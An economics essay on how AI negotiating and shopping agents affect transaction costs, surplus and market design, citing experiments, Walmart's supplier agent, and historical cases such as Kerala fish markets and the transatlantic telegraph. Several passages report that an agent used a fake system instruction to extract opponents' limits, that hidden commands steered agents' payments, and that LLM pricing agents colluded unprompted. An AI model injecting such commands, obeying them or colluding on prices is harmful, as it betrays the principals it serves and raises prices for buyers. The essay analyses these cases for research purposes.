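Other experiments found less benefit from a friendly manner. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that agreeableness lowered the number of points scored in simulated hiring negotiations. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic allowed for this the difference was no longer statistically significant. Conversation seems to help only a little in a negotiation over two numbers. When Liang and Xu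 let agents exchange only numbers, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the surplus fell from 95.4% to 92.8% of the maximum.

One of the agents that claimed the most value in the competition used *prompt injection*, which means hiding commands for an AI model in text that it reads. It sent opponents a fake system instruction asking for three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, with a promise that the agent wouldn't see their answers. Opponents that complied revealed their principals' limits. If everyone's limits leaked, private information would no longer prevent deals, but principals would soon learn not to trust their agents with their real limits.

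In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had agents negotiate supply contracts and misled some of them into believing their own costs were higher than they were. This could increase the supplier's profit, but it reduced the retailer's profit and their combined profit. A principal that bluffs in its instructions to its agent could have the same effect.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra examined whether differences between people persist when agents bargain for them. Each participant wrote instructions for both a buyer's and a seller's agent to negotiate over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so every pair had $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and earned more if their agents did better. Another group negotiated over the same car person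 to person.

Prices varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people did, although they should have bunched together if agents made everyone an equally good negotiator. Characteristics such as gender and personality, which the agents had no information about, explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and a statistical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63%. Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to write instructions that make an agent do what its principal wants "machine fluency". Since every pair had the same $4,000 to share, greater fluency could add to the total surplus only by preventing failed negotiations.

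Imas and colleagues report that a better model made little difference, but in Project Deal the model mattered and the style of the instructions didn't. The studies' designs may explain the different results. The Camry participants wrote and tested detailed strategies, which left less for the model to decide. In Project Deal, the instructions came from a short interview with Claude, so more depended on the model. Either way, principals who can't write good instructions or afford a good model could keep paying a little too much.

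### Deals that lose money

Liang and Xu told their agents to refuse any contract that would lose money for their own side. The weakest group of models still accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, mostly because of two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, that don't reason at length before they answer. When GPT-4o-mini negotiated for both sides, 36.2% of contracts lost money for one of them, and when Qwen2.5-14B did, 20.0% did. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is in the same group but reasons before it answers, had a rate of 2.9%.

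In about four fifths of these cases, a retailer's agent paid more than the goods would earn. A seller only has to compare the payment with the cost of production, but a buyer has to work out expected sales from uncertain demand. An ordinary program could do this calculation and block a bad contract before the agent signs it. Every agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition also used GPT-4o-mini, so the competition's results may not carry over to agents that calculate better.

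Consumers' agents can make similar mistakes. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had agents haggle over real consumer products and found that some overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals. Some models also got much better deals for their users than others.

A price check can't catch every bad purchase. One Project Deal agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the person already owned. The agent had guessed the person's taste correctly but had not learned from the interview what they owned. A second snowboard could be worth much less to the buyer than its price, even if that price was well within the budget.

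### An agent trained to sell

General-purpose models learn to be helpful and agreeable, which may make them poor hagglers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a fairly small model specifically to sell. In each negotiation the seller faced three buyers with secret budgets and could send only seven messages in total, so it had to choose how to divide them among the buyers. The training rewarded the seller for capturing more of the gap between its cost and the list price, and penalised it for selling below cost.

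In one example, the model had three potential buyers for a baby product that cost $18.75. Before training, it sent all its messages to the first buyer and sold the product for $19.00. After training, it began by quoting the list price of $34.99 to all three. When two of them hardly raised their offers, it concentrated on the third, whose budget was $38.37, and sold for $32.50.

On 128 new products, the trained seller made a deal 83% of the time and captured 70% of the gap between cost and list price in those deals. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning, made a deal 68% of the time and captured 18%. GPT-5.1 never sold below cost, but other untrained models did in up to 38% of negotiations.

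The trained seller's higher prices were transfers from buyers, but its choice of buyer also created surplus. Over 99% of its deals were with the buyer who had the largest budget. GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers, but only 38% of its deals were with the one who had the largest budget, hardly better than picking one of the three at random. Selling an item to someone who would pay $30 when another buyer would pay $38 loses $8 of potential surplus. Easier search should prevent such mismatches, but GPT-5.1's result suggests that contacting more buyers isn't enough if the agent can't tell who values the item most.

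The second test had five buyers, with more varied budgets and bargaining styles. The trained seller again earned the most, but it sold in only 71% of negotiations, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 never sold below cost in this test either, so a worthwhile deal must usually have been available, and the trained seller missed it about a quarter of the time by holding out for more. Liu and colleagues call this "strategic selectivity". An agent that does better for its own principal can therefore lead to fewer trades, leaving some buyers without a deal, as a monopolist's high price does.

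### Agents compared with people

Agents could increase output by making better deals than people or by making similar ones with less labour. The evidence for better deals is mixed. Kirshner, Pan and Wu compared their agents with people who had played the same supply-contract game in an earlier study. The agents were more willing to agree, which raised total profit but could make the split more unequal.

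*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several leading language models in a trading game and found that both groups created similar surplus. The language models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people's offers were refused more often. Statistical agents built specially for the game made aggressive offers that others often rejected, but they earned more than either group. The language models' higher acceptance rate seems to have saved few valuable trades that people would have missed.

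In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used cases from a negotiation course at an elite business school and found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had taken a semester of instruction. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that four language models made extreme offers and stuck to them whatever their bargaining position, while people adapted. It also found that newer models were no better. The two papers tested different models on different tasks, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the stronger performance comes from the more recent model.

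People also do well in the kind of supply negotiation that Liang and Xu studied. In laboratory experiments cited in their paper, human bargainers with private information reached agreement at high rates and with little delay, so an agreement rate of 98.9% is a smaller improvement than it sounds. For simple purchases, an agent's most likely benefit is saving a person time while reaching about the same deal.

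### Walmart and its small suppliers

Large companies already use negotiating agents with real suppliers. Pactum, a software company, provides one to Walmart for contracts too small to justify a human negotiator's time. The pilot covered suppliers of goods and services that Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a conference organiser, reports the results, citing a *Harvard Business Review* article. Of 100 suppliers that Walmart invited, 64% reached a deal, compared with a target of 20%. The negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% of what it spent with these suppliers and got an average of 35 more days to pay them. ASCM, a supply-chain association, reports that the share of suppliers reaching a deal later rose to 68% and the savings to 3%.

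Many of the figures come from companies with an interest in them. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* cites Pactum as the source for the 3% saving and for the claim that its software negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once. It cites Bloomberg for the reports that deals took days instead of weeks and that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person. Pactum's chief executive, Martin Rand, told Fortune (2021) that a customer like Walmart gained 2.8–6.8% on each deal, and Pactum now advertises typical cost reductions of 1–7%. None of these figures has a comparison group, so they don't show how many suppliers would have accepted the same terms in a standard letter.

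If Walmart spends $100,000 a year on shopping carts and its AI agent negotiates a 3% discount, the $3,000 is a transfer from the supplier, because the factory still makes the same carts with the same labour and steel. If nobody at Walmart would have renegotiated the contract by hand, the agent also saved Walmart no negotiating labour, and it added a negotiation that takes up some of the supplier's time.

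Later payment can reduce the total surplus. Suppose Walmart can borrow at 5% a year and the supplier at 10%. Paying a $100,000 bill 35 days later saves Walmart about $480 in interest and costs the supplier about $960. Both would be better off if they kept the original payment date and cut the price by $700 instead.

According to Chain Store Age, Rand argues that efficient negotiation is "not a zero-sum game" and that if one party wins with Pactum, the other will too. This is true of some contracts. If Walmart ordered carts twice a year instead of every month, the supplier might save $5,000 on deliveries while Walmart spent $1,000 more on storage. The change would create $4,000 of surplus, and with a $3,000 discount each side would gain $2,000. Suppliers could refuse the chatbot's terms, so those that accepted may have received something in return. But a buyer's percentage saving looks the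 same whether it comes from a change like this or from a smaller margin for the supplier.

Pactum also claims a result that is closer to a reduction in transaction costs. It says that SUEZ, a French water and waste company, cut the time it takes to process purchase requests by 90% and eliminated 80% of manual reviews. If that freed staff for other work without giving suppliers more to do, it was a real saving rather than a transfer.

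### Time and surplus that nobody measured

None of these studies measured how much time agents save buyers and sellers combined, the most direct test of whether agents reduce transaction costs. Project Deal gives a rough idea of how large the saving could be. Its 69 interviews took less than ten minutes each, so they took less than 11.5 hours in total, or under four minutes per deal. If each deal would otherwise have taken the buyer and the seller ten minutes each, the agents saved about 50 hours. But nobody timed employees haggling for themselves, and many might never have listed small items such as a bag of ping-pong balls without an agent. For sales that would not otherwise have happened, the gain was the surplus from the new trade, less the time it took to arrange and hand over the goods.

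The time people spend checking an agent's work is also missing. Project Deal avoided this checking by making every deal final without approval, which Anthropic says is not how people should deploy agents in the real world. A buyer might accept the risk of an occasional duplicate with a $20 item, but few people would buy a car without approving the deal. A buyer who spent an hour reading through an agent's negotiations to avoid half an hour of haggling would lose time overall.

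Most of the experiments also end when the two sides agree. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations, so an agent that bargained hard never had to deal with the same opponent again. A supplier that accepts 3% less from Walmart's chatbot can deliver later, use cheaper materials or raise its price the following year, and any of these would reduce the saving.

Measuring the surplus in a real market is harder because it requires knowing both sides' reservation prices. Larsen estimated these for human car dealers from auction records. The same approach could work for agents if an auction house randomly assigned them to some of its telephone negotiations, then compared those negotiations with the rest by how many sales went through and how many hours both sides spent.

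## Markets in which most buyers and sellers use agents

An auction-house experiment of that kind would show how much a user gains from an agent while most other traders still bargain for themselves. Part of that gain may come from people who have no agent or who spend time answering one, and that part could shrink or vanish once everyone has an agent.

### Congestion

In the earlier quote example, an agent cut the buyer's cost per quote from $2 to 2 cents, so the buyer asked 50 sellers instead of five and spent $9 less on search. Suppose each reply costs a seller 30 cents in staff time. The 45 extra replies cost sellers $13.50, so the two sides together spend $4.50 more on requesting and answering quotes. The price also falls by $9, so the buyer is $18 better off and has no reason to send fewer enquiries.

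Sellers could correct this by charging 30 cents per quote, their cost of replying. The buyer would then pay 32 cents per quote and, under the same stopping rule, ask 12.5 sellers on average.

| | Person asks, free quotes | Agent asks, free quotes | Agent asks, 30-cent fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of quotes | 5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Buyer's cost of asking, without fees | $10.00 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
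| Sellers' cost of replying | $1.50 | $15.00 | $3.75 |
| Total cost of search | $11.50 | $16.00 | $4.00 |

If sellers' agents could reply for a cent, 50 replies would cost only 50 cents and nobody would need a fee to prevent congestion. Congestion is harder to prevent where a person has to read an application, show a flat or interview a candidate.

Buyers' agents may also ask fewer sellers than the example assumes. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market at Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, and each business also had an agent. When a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, most models still contacted only a few. The customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents seem to have become worse at picking out suitable restaurants as the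 list grew, whereas in search theory an extra option can't hurt a buyer who is free to ignore it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

Job markets provide evidence from real transactions. In mid-2023, Wiles and Horton randomly offered AI-written drafts of job posts to new employers on an online labour market (*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, 2025). Employers who got the offer spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they made no more hires than those who did not. An earlier draft of the paper, *More, but Worse* (2024), put the usual writing time at eight minutes, so each employer saved three or four minutes. It also reported that jobseekers sent 106,565 extra applications, which led to no additional hires. Wiles and Horton estimate that the harm per post was six times the value of the time employers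 saved.

Some of the extra posts came from employers who only wanted to see who would apply. Jobseekers could once spot these posts because a long, detailed post suggested a serious employer. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* explains that the AI drafts were all about the same length, so this clue disappeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the drafts, which were often generic. A newer model could write a more specific post, but that post would still make a half-hearted employer look serious.

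In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the applications that programmers send to employers on Freelancer.com. Before language models, a one-standard-deviation increase in how well an application was tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in their bid. Bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and more capable workers found it easier, so a tailored application was evidence of ability. Once software could tailor any application, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

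Galdin and Silbert simulated the older market without written applications, so that employers saw only workers' bids and profiles. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Hires per job fell by 1.5% and average wages by 5%. Total surplus fell by 1%, even though workers no longer spent time writing. Premise 1 holds in this simulation because applying took less time, but premise 2 fails because the market produced slightly fewer trades and worse matches.

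Fees might help here too. Wiles suggests charging employers 10 cents or a dollar to use the drafting tool. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* examines an online labour market that made workers pay to apply. Workers sent fewer applications, chose jobs that suited them better and put more effort into each application, and matching improved. But they also became more cautious and avoided jobs that needed unfamiliar skills or came from employers in other time zones, which may have included some of the best matches.

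Fees can also deter good applicants. Marginal Revolution's *Should you make it easier for people to apply?* (2021) describes an experiment in Ethiopia in which an employer attracted more talented applicants by paying people a little to apply. Applying was expensive there, especially for able jobseekers, whereas agents make it too easy. A cap on applications is a milder remedy than a fee if employers can lift it. Horton, Vasserman and Watt tested a cap that an employer could remove with one click in *Reducing congestion in labor markets* (2024). The cap cut applications by 11% and had no detectable effect on hiring or match quality, so the missing applications seem to have been worth very little.

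### Bargaining arms races

Suppose the buyer and seller of the used car would split their $2,000 surplus evenly if both had basic agents. A stronger agent costs $200 and gets its user an extra $500 of the surplus when the other side has a basic one. If both sides have stronger agents, they again split the surplus evenly. The table shows what each side has left after paying for its agent.

| | Seller has a basic agent | Seller has a stronger agent |
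|---|---|---|
| **Buyer has a basic agent** | Buyer $1,000, seller $1,000 | Buyer $500, seller $1,300 |
| **Buyer has a stronger agent** | Buyer $1,300, seller $500 | Buyer $800, seller $800 |

The buyer and seller are each $300 better off with the stronger agent, whatever the other does. Both therefore pay for one, and each ends up with $200 less than if neither had. They could agree to use basic agents, but neither can easily check how much computing power the other's agent is using.

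In Project Deal, using the stronger model shifted prices in the user's favor by about $2.50 on items that sold for $20 on average. A user might reasonably pay up to that much per deal for the stronger model, and most of that money would be spent on gaining at the other party's expense.

The amount of money wasted in an arms race depends on what a stronger agent costs. Shahidi and colleagues point out that the best human negotiators are expensive partly because they are scarce, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost. If the stronger agent cost $5 instead of $200, both sides would still buy it but would waste only $10 in total. Where AI agents replace lawyers or brokers who charge a percentage of the deal, both sides could spend less on bargaining than they do now.

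Sellers may also compete on speed. In the Magentic Marketplace simulation, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues calculate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and warn of an arms race for response speed. A restaurant could gain more from faster software than from better food. The customer buys one meal either way, so spending on speed mainly determines which restaurant sells it. A marketplace could remove most of this advantage by holding all proposals for a minute and showing them together in random order.

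### Obfuscation and steering

When buyers can compare prices easily, sellers have a reason to make comparison harder. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison's *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009) documented this among shops that sold computer memory through the price-comparison site Pricewatch. Buyers were so sensitive to price that a shop had to be near the top of the list to sell much. Some shops listed a cheap, low-quality module to get there, then used their own websites to persuade visitors to buy a better one at a higher margin.

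Charging shoppers different prices also makes comparison harder. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which 437 volunteers shopped for the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said its price tests were limited and random, and ended them within two weeks of the report.

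An agent can read the small print and add up delivery charges without getting tired, so Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to resist many of the tricks that work on people. Sellers could respond by designing their pages for agents. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this might work by having three models choose from eight products on a mock shopping page and randomly varying each product's position, price, rating and labels.

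The models were more likely to choose products with lower prices and higher ratings, as a sensible shopper would, but position also affected their choices. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made the agent about five times as likely to buy it. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. With an "Overall Pick" badge, a seller could charge 65–138% more without losing sales, depending on the model. On a real site the badge might be a sign of quality, but a platform that awards it would have great influence over what agents buy.

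When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 also failed to choose it about 9% of the time. If agents overlook small price cuts, sellers gain less by making them, and competition weakens.

Allouah and colleagues then had another AI agent rewrite one product's description to appeal to buyers' agents, without inventing features. This raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. About three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points. The added sales came from competitors, and since the products hadn't changed, some agents presumably bought a less suitable one. If every seller rewrote its descriptions, much of the advantage would probably cancel out, as it does when both sides use stronger bargaining agents.

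More recent tests suggest that listing order influences better agents less. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that agents chose the first of two products 56.3% of the time. For price-sensitive models, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, but for two weaker models it was worth more than 80%. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position affected choices mainly when models reasoned less. Users could therefore reduce this bias by paying for more computation.

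The evidence on popularity claims is mixed. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered the share of correct shopping choices by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points across the models tested. In Magentic Marketplace, similar claims had little effect on the strongest models, but some weaker models sent almost all their payments to businesses whose descriptions contained hidden commands for AI models.

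### Collusion

Sellers' agents might also learn to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple programs learn by trial and error to set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they settled on prices well above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for long enough to make undercutting unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

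Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached high prices, again without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites both studies as evidence that independent agents can collude in repeated price-setting games.

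Collusion transfers money from buyers to sellers and prevents some trades. Suppose 100 buyers have limits spread evenly from $0 to $100, and a product costs $20 to make. At a competitive price of $20, 80 of them buy it, and the total surplus is $3,200. If the sellers collude on $60, the price a monopolist would choose, only 40 people buy. Those buyers pay $40 more each, a transfer of $1,600. The other 40, whose limits are between $20 and $60, no longer buy, and the $800 of surplus from their trades is lost.

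Bargaining could make collusion either harder or more harmful to buyers. The simulated sellers could see each other's prices, but a discount that two agents negotiate in private is hard for a rival to detect and punish. However, if colluding sellers had agents that could estimate each buyer's limit, they might charge each of the 80 buyers close to that limit. All the trades would still happen, but sellers would get nearly all of the $3,200.

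Sellers can also coordinate through a shared software supplier. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, as a party to coordination between landlords. Candelon and colleagues report that a proposed settlement from November 2025 would bar RealPage from feeding competitors' current private data into its models. A company whose agents negotiate for many competing sellers would raise the same concern, because it could see all their private discounts.

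### Platform agents and agents that users bring

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the user on many sites, and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's agent needs little setup and can use data that outsiders can't see. But it may favour the platform and probably won't look for a better price elsewhere.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books. People chose sponsored books much more often when a conversational AI system actively promoted them than when they appeared in ordinary search results. But participants were not significantly less likely to prefer their book to $1, so the experiments didn't show that steering left them with worse books. An agent may favour some products even without a sponsor.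 Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, found that models tend to recommend their own maker's coding tools.

Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, expect agents to operate either in "walled gardens", where a few companies control which agents can deal with each other, or on an open web, where any agent can deal with any other. The owner of a walled garden could screen out fraudulent sellers and insure users against mistakes, but it could also charge sellers for prominence and keep much of the surplus. An open web would make it easier to go directly to a seller, but users would still need a way to tell which sellers they can trust.

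Retailers already differ in how much access they give AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Amazon blocks outside agents and builds its own. Walmart sells through Google's Gemini, but its own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket when a shopper picks a Walmart product. Tapestry, a fashion company, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout.

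Amazon also sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user, arguing that the agent entered its store without permission while disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked Comet from the store. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated that order because "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". The appeals court declined to rehear the matter in September, and the underlying case continues.

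Amazon has continued to block agents since the ruling. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Agentic AI* that Amazon, citing its conditions of use, stopped Meta's personal agent, Muse, from browsing and buying for users. Users also had trouble with Muse on other sites, including eBay and Delta Airlines.

If agents can't compare Amazon's prices with those of other shops, Amazon has less reason to match them. In the earlier two-shop example, prices fell only because some buyers had agents that checked both shops. But retailers also have legitimate costs, because agents load pages without looking at the advertisements that help pay for them. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, now lets site owners charge agents for each visit. Such a charge works like the 30-cent fee for a quote if it matches the cost of the visit, but a retailer could also set it high enough to keep competing agents out.

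Consumer use has grown quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can also browse, send email and make purchases. They are now available to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026).

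Much of what consumers' AI agents do is search for products. According to data from the security company HUMAN, cited by Mousicos, Muse makes 72% of daily requests from AI agents, and 84% of its requests are for product and search pages. PYMNTS estimates that about 61 million Americans start their shopping research with AI, but 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases still ended on Amazon's own website. For now, consumers' agents are more likely to affect the cost of finding a product than the cost of haggling over it.

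### Rules for markets with agents

Congestion, arms races and steering all depend on a market's rules, which its operator can change. A marketplace could give each person ten free enquiries a month, for example, but this would work only if it could stop one person from opening 50 accounts. Shahidi and colleagues discuss several ways to verify that an account belongs to a unique person, including digital identity documents and the World Foundation's iris scans. Iris scans would be of little use without mass adoption. A fee per enquiry needs no identity check, because opening more accounts doesn't help anyone avoid it.

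Identity checks also have a disadvantage for buyers. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously because owners would have asked higher prices if they had known who the buyer was. CarEdge's agent uses an alias for a similar reason. A system could confirm that an agent represents a real person without revealing the person's name, but sellers would learn less about whether the buyer is reliable.

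Another remedy is to limit how often people can signal special interest. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) points out that "you are my first choice!" isn't credible in a cover letter, because an applicant can write it to everyone. American medical graduates therefore get a limited number of signals to send to the hospital training programmes they most want to join, and some specialties have gold and silver signals. An agent could write 1,000 flattering cover letters but couldn't send more signals than its principal has. Such a limit would restore some of the information that tailored applications once gave employers. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on advertising as another way for jobseekers to show real interest.

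Agents could also replace much of the negotiation with a formal matching system such as deferred acceptance, where nobody gains by responding first or haggling for longer. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could build the ranked lists this system requires from a description of what their principals want. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares free negotiation markets, in which agents exchange messages for up to 30 rounds, with formal markets, in which each agent on the proposing side makes a single decision.

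The quality of a list depends on the information used to make it, and someone may still have to examine each candidate. Training programmes in one real market with deferred acceptance had to screen every applicant, so He and Magnac (2022) tested application costs there in *Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets*. They warn that higher application costs can reduce congestion but lower match quality.

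*The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) analyses matching when each participant can evaluate only a few possible partners. Few matches are then possible, and requiring them to be stable reduces the number further. A set of matches is stable if no two people would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Some sets that would match more people are unstable, so the requirement excludes them.

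Agents would ease this limit if their principals trusted them to evaluate candidates. But if a hospital still wants its own doctors to interview applicants before it ranks them, the doctors' time limits the number of interviews, however many applications the agents send.

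## What earlier falls in transaction costs did

Most of the evidence on markets full of AI agents comes from simulations, but economists have measured what happened in real markets when phones, telegraph cables and websites made search and communication cheaper. Fish and cotton went to places where people valued them more, and life insurance mostly got cheaper. In American finance and house sales, customers still pay intermediaries a large percentage, even though the intermediaries' information costs have fallen sharply.

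### Mobile phones and fish in Kerala

Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, studied sardine fishing off Kerala, in southern India. Crews sold their catch at beach markets about 15 kilometres apart, most of which opened for only three hours each morning. They couldn't find out prices while at sea and had time to visit only one market, so they nearly always went to the nearest. On 14 January 1997, 11 fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their fish. At two markets within 15 kilometres of Badagara, sardines cost nearly 10 rupees a kilogram and 27 buyers were about to leave with nothing.

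Mobile phone service reached three stretches of this coast in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing crews every week from 1996 to 2001 and compared each stretch with those that already had phones or still lacked them. Crews with phones called several buyers from the sea, agreed a price and sailed to the best market. After phones arrived, 30–40% of crews sold outside their home market on an average day, up from almost none.

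After phones arrived, the standard deviation of fish prices across markets on a given morning fell from 60–70% of the average price to 15% or less. The share of crews that failed to sell their catch fell from 5–8% to zero. Each stretch of coast changed within weeks of getting phones and hardly at all when its neighbours got them, so a general improvement in the fish trade is unlikely to explain the changes.

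On average, crews earned 205 rupees a day more and spent 72 more on phones and fuel, so their profits rose by 133 rupees, or 8–9%. Even crews without phones gained 97 rupees a day, because crews with phones took their fish elsewhere on days with a large catch. Consumers paid about 4% less. Since buyers and sellers both gained, the phones must have created new surplus, but part of the change was a transfer, because crews received about 5% less per kilogram for the fish they sold.

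The surplus came from selling fish that crews used to dump and from moving fish to towns that were short of it, not from a larger catch. Suppose a kilogram sells for 2 rupees at one beach and 9 at another 30 kilometres away, and the fuel to move it costs 1.5 rupees. Moving the fish creates a surplus of 5.5 rupees, however the crew and the buyers divide it. As premise 3 requires, people got more useful output from the same catch, at a small extra cost in fuel and phone bills.

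The fishermen gained a lot, but consumers gained only about 4 rupees a month per person, out of total spending of 678 rupees. Jensen also warns that phones had such a large effect because fish spoils. A crew that misjudged the market lost the day's catch, whereas a farmer can store grain and try again. The Oxford Internet Institute likewise questions how representative the Kerala findings are.

### The telegraph and cotton

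The cotton trade can show whether better information also helps when goods keep for months. On 28 July 1866, the first lasting transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time news took to cross the ocean from about ten days by steamship to about one. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, collected daily cotton prices and shipments from newspapers in New York and Liverpool for a year before and a year after the cable. Four earlier attempts to lay a cable had failed, so merchants could hardly have planned for when the fifth would succeed.

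Before the transatlantic telegraph, the delay in news from Liverpool affected how much cotton New York merchants shipped. On 30 September 1865, demand from British mills pushed the Liverpool price up from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound within two days. Merchants in New York didn't learn of this until 9 October, when the price there jumped and they shipped an unusually large amount. With a telegraph, that cotton could have left more than a week earlier.

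After the transatlantic telegraph cable opened, the average gap between cotton prices in New York and Liverpool fell by 35% and its variance fell by 93%. Average daily cotton exports from New York to Liverpool rose by 37%, from 460 to 632 bales. American cotton production was still recovering from the Civil War, but the results held when Steinwender allowed for supply and shipping costs. Before the cable, prices had also diverged more when bad weather delayed the mail ships, which suggests that faster news caused the changes.

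Steinwender estimated the surplus lost to late news from three quantities:

- *g* is the difference between the New York price when cotton leaves and the Liverpool price when it arrives, beyond the cost of shipping.
- *b* is how far an extra thousand bales would lower the Liverpool price.
- *s* is how far buying an extra thousand bales would raise the New York price.

If merchants could foresee the Liverpool price, they would adjust shipments by *g*/(*b* + *s*) thousand bales, enough to close the gap. The first bale would create a surplus of *g* a pound and the last almost none, so the average is *g*/2. The loss is therefore at least *g*²/(2(*b* + *s*)) a day. With her estimates of about 0.05 pence for *b* and 1.8 pence for *s*, the loss is about £450 a day for a gap of 1 penny a pound and about £1,800 for a gap of 2 pence.

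The loss depends on the square of the price gap, so large gaps cause most of it. A constant gap of 1 penny wastes £450 a day, while a gap that alternates between zero and 2 pence wastes £900 a day on average. A study of average prices alone would miss this difference. About three quarters of the telegraph's benefit came from smaller swings in the gap, because merchants timed their cotton shipments better. The rest came from higher average exports.

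Steinwender estimated the total benefit at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports, with a range of 4–13%. The estimate excludes transfers between growers, merchants and mills, so all of it is new surplus. Many merchants competed, and their market shares changed little, so a fall in their profit margins probably does not explain the narrower price gap.

### Comparison sites and life insurance

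Around 1996, several American websites began showing quotes for *term life insurance*, which pays out if the customer dies within a fixed period. Brown and Goolsbee (2002), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, combined data on individual policies sold between 1992 and 1997 with a survey of internet use. They compared groups, such as people of the same age in the same state, to test whether prices fell faster for those that went online faster.

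Term life insurance prices did fall faster for those groups once the comparison sites appeared. Earlier growth in their internet use had no such effect. Internet use also didn't affect the price of whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings and which the sites didn't compare. If better health in the groups that went online had caused the fall in term prices, whole life insurance would probably have become cheaper too. Brown and Goolsbee estimated that the growth of internet use from 1995 to 1997 reduced term prices by 8–15%.

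They multiplied this price fall by the $1.44 billion that people spent on new term policies in 1995 and estimated that consumers gained $115–215 million a year. Those customers would have bought insurance anyway, so most of the benefit was a transfer from insurers. Chicago Booth's *Life Insurance in the Information Age* similarly describes the overall fall in term prices in the 1990s as savings for consumers and lost profits for insurers.

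Lower prices probably attracted some new customers, but the surplus from their policies would be much smaller than existing customers' savings. Suppose prices fall by 10%, to a level that just covers insurers' costs, and sales rise by 5%. Existing customers save $144 million, while new customers gain about $3.6 million, because on average they value a policy at only slightly more than the new price. The sites also saved people time, which Brown and Goolsbee didn't measure.

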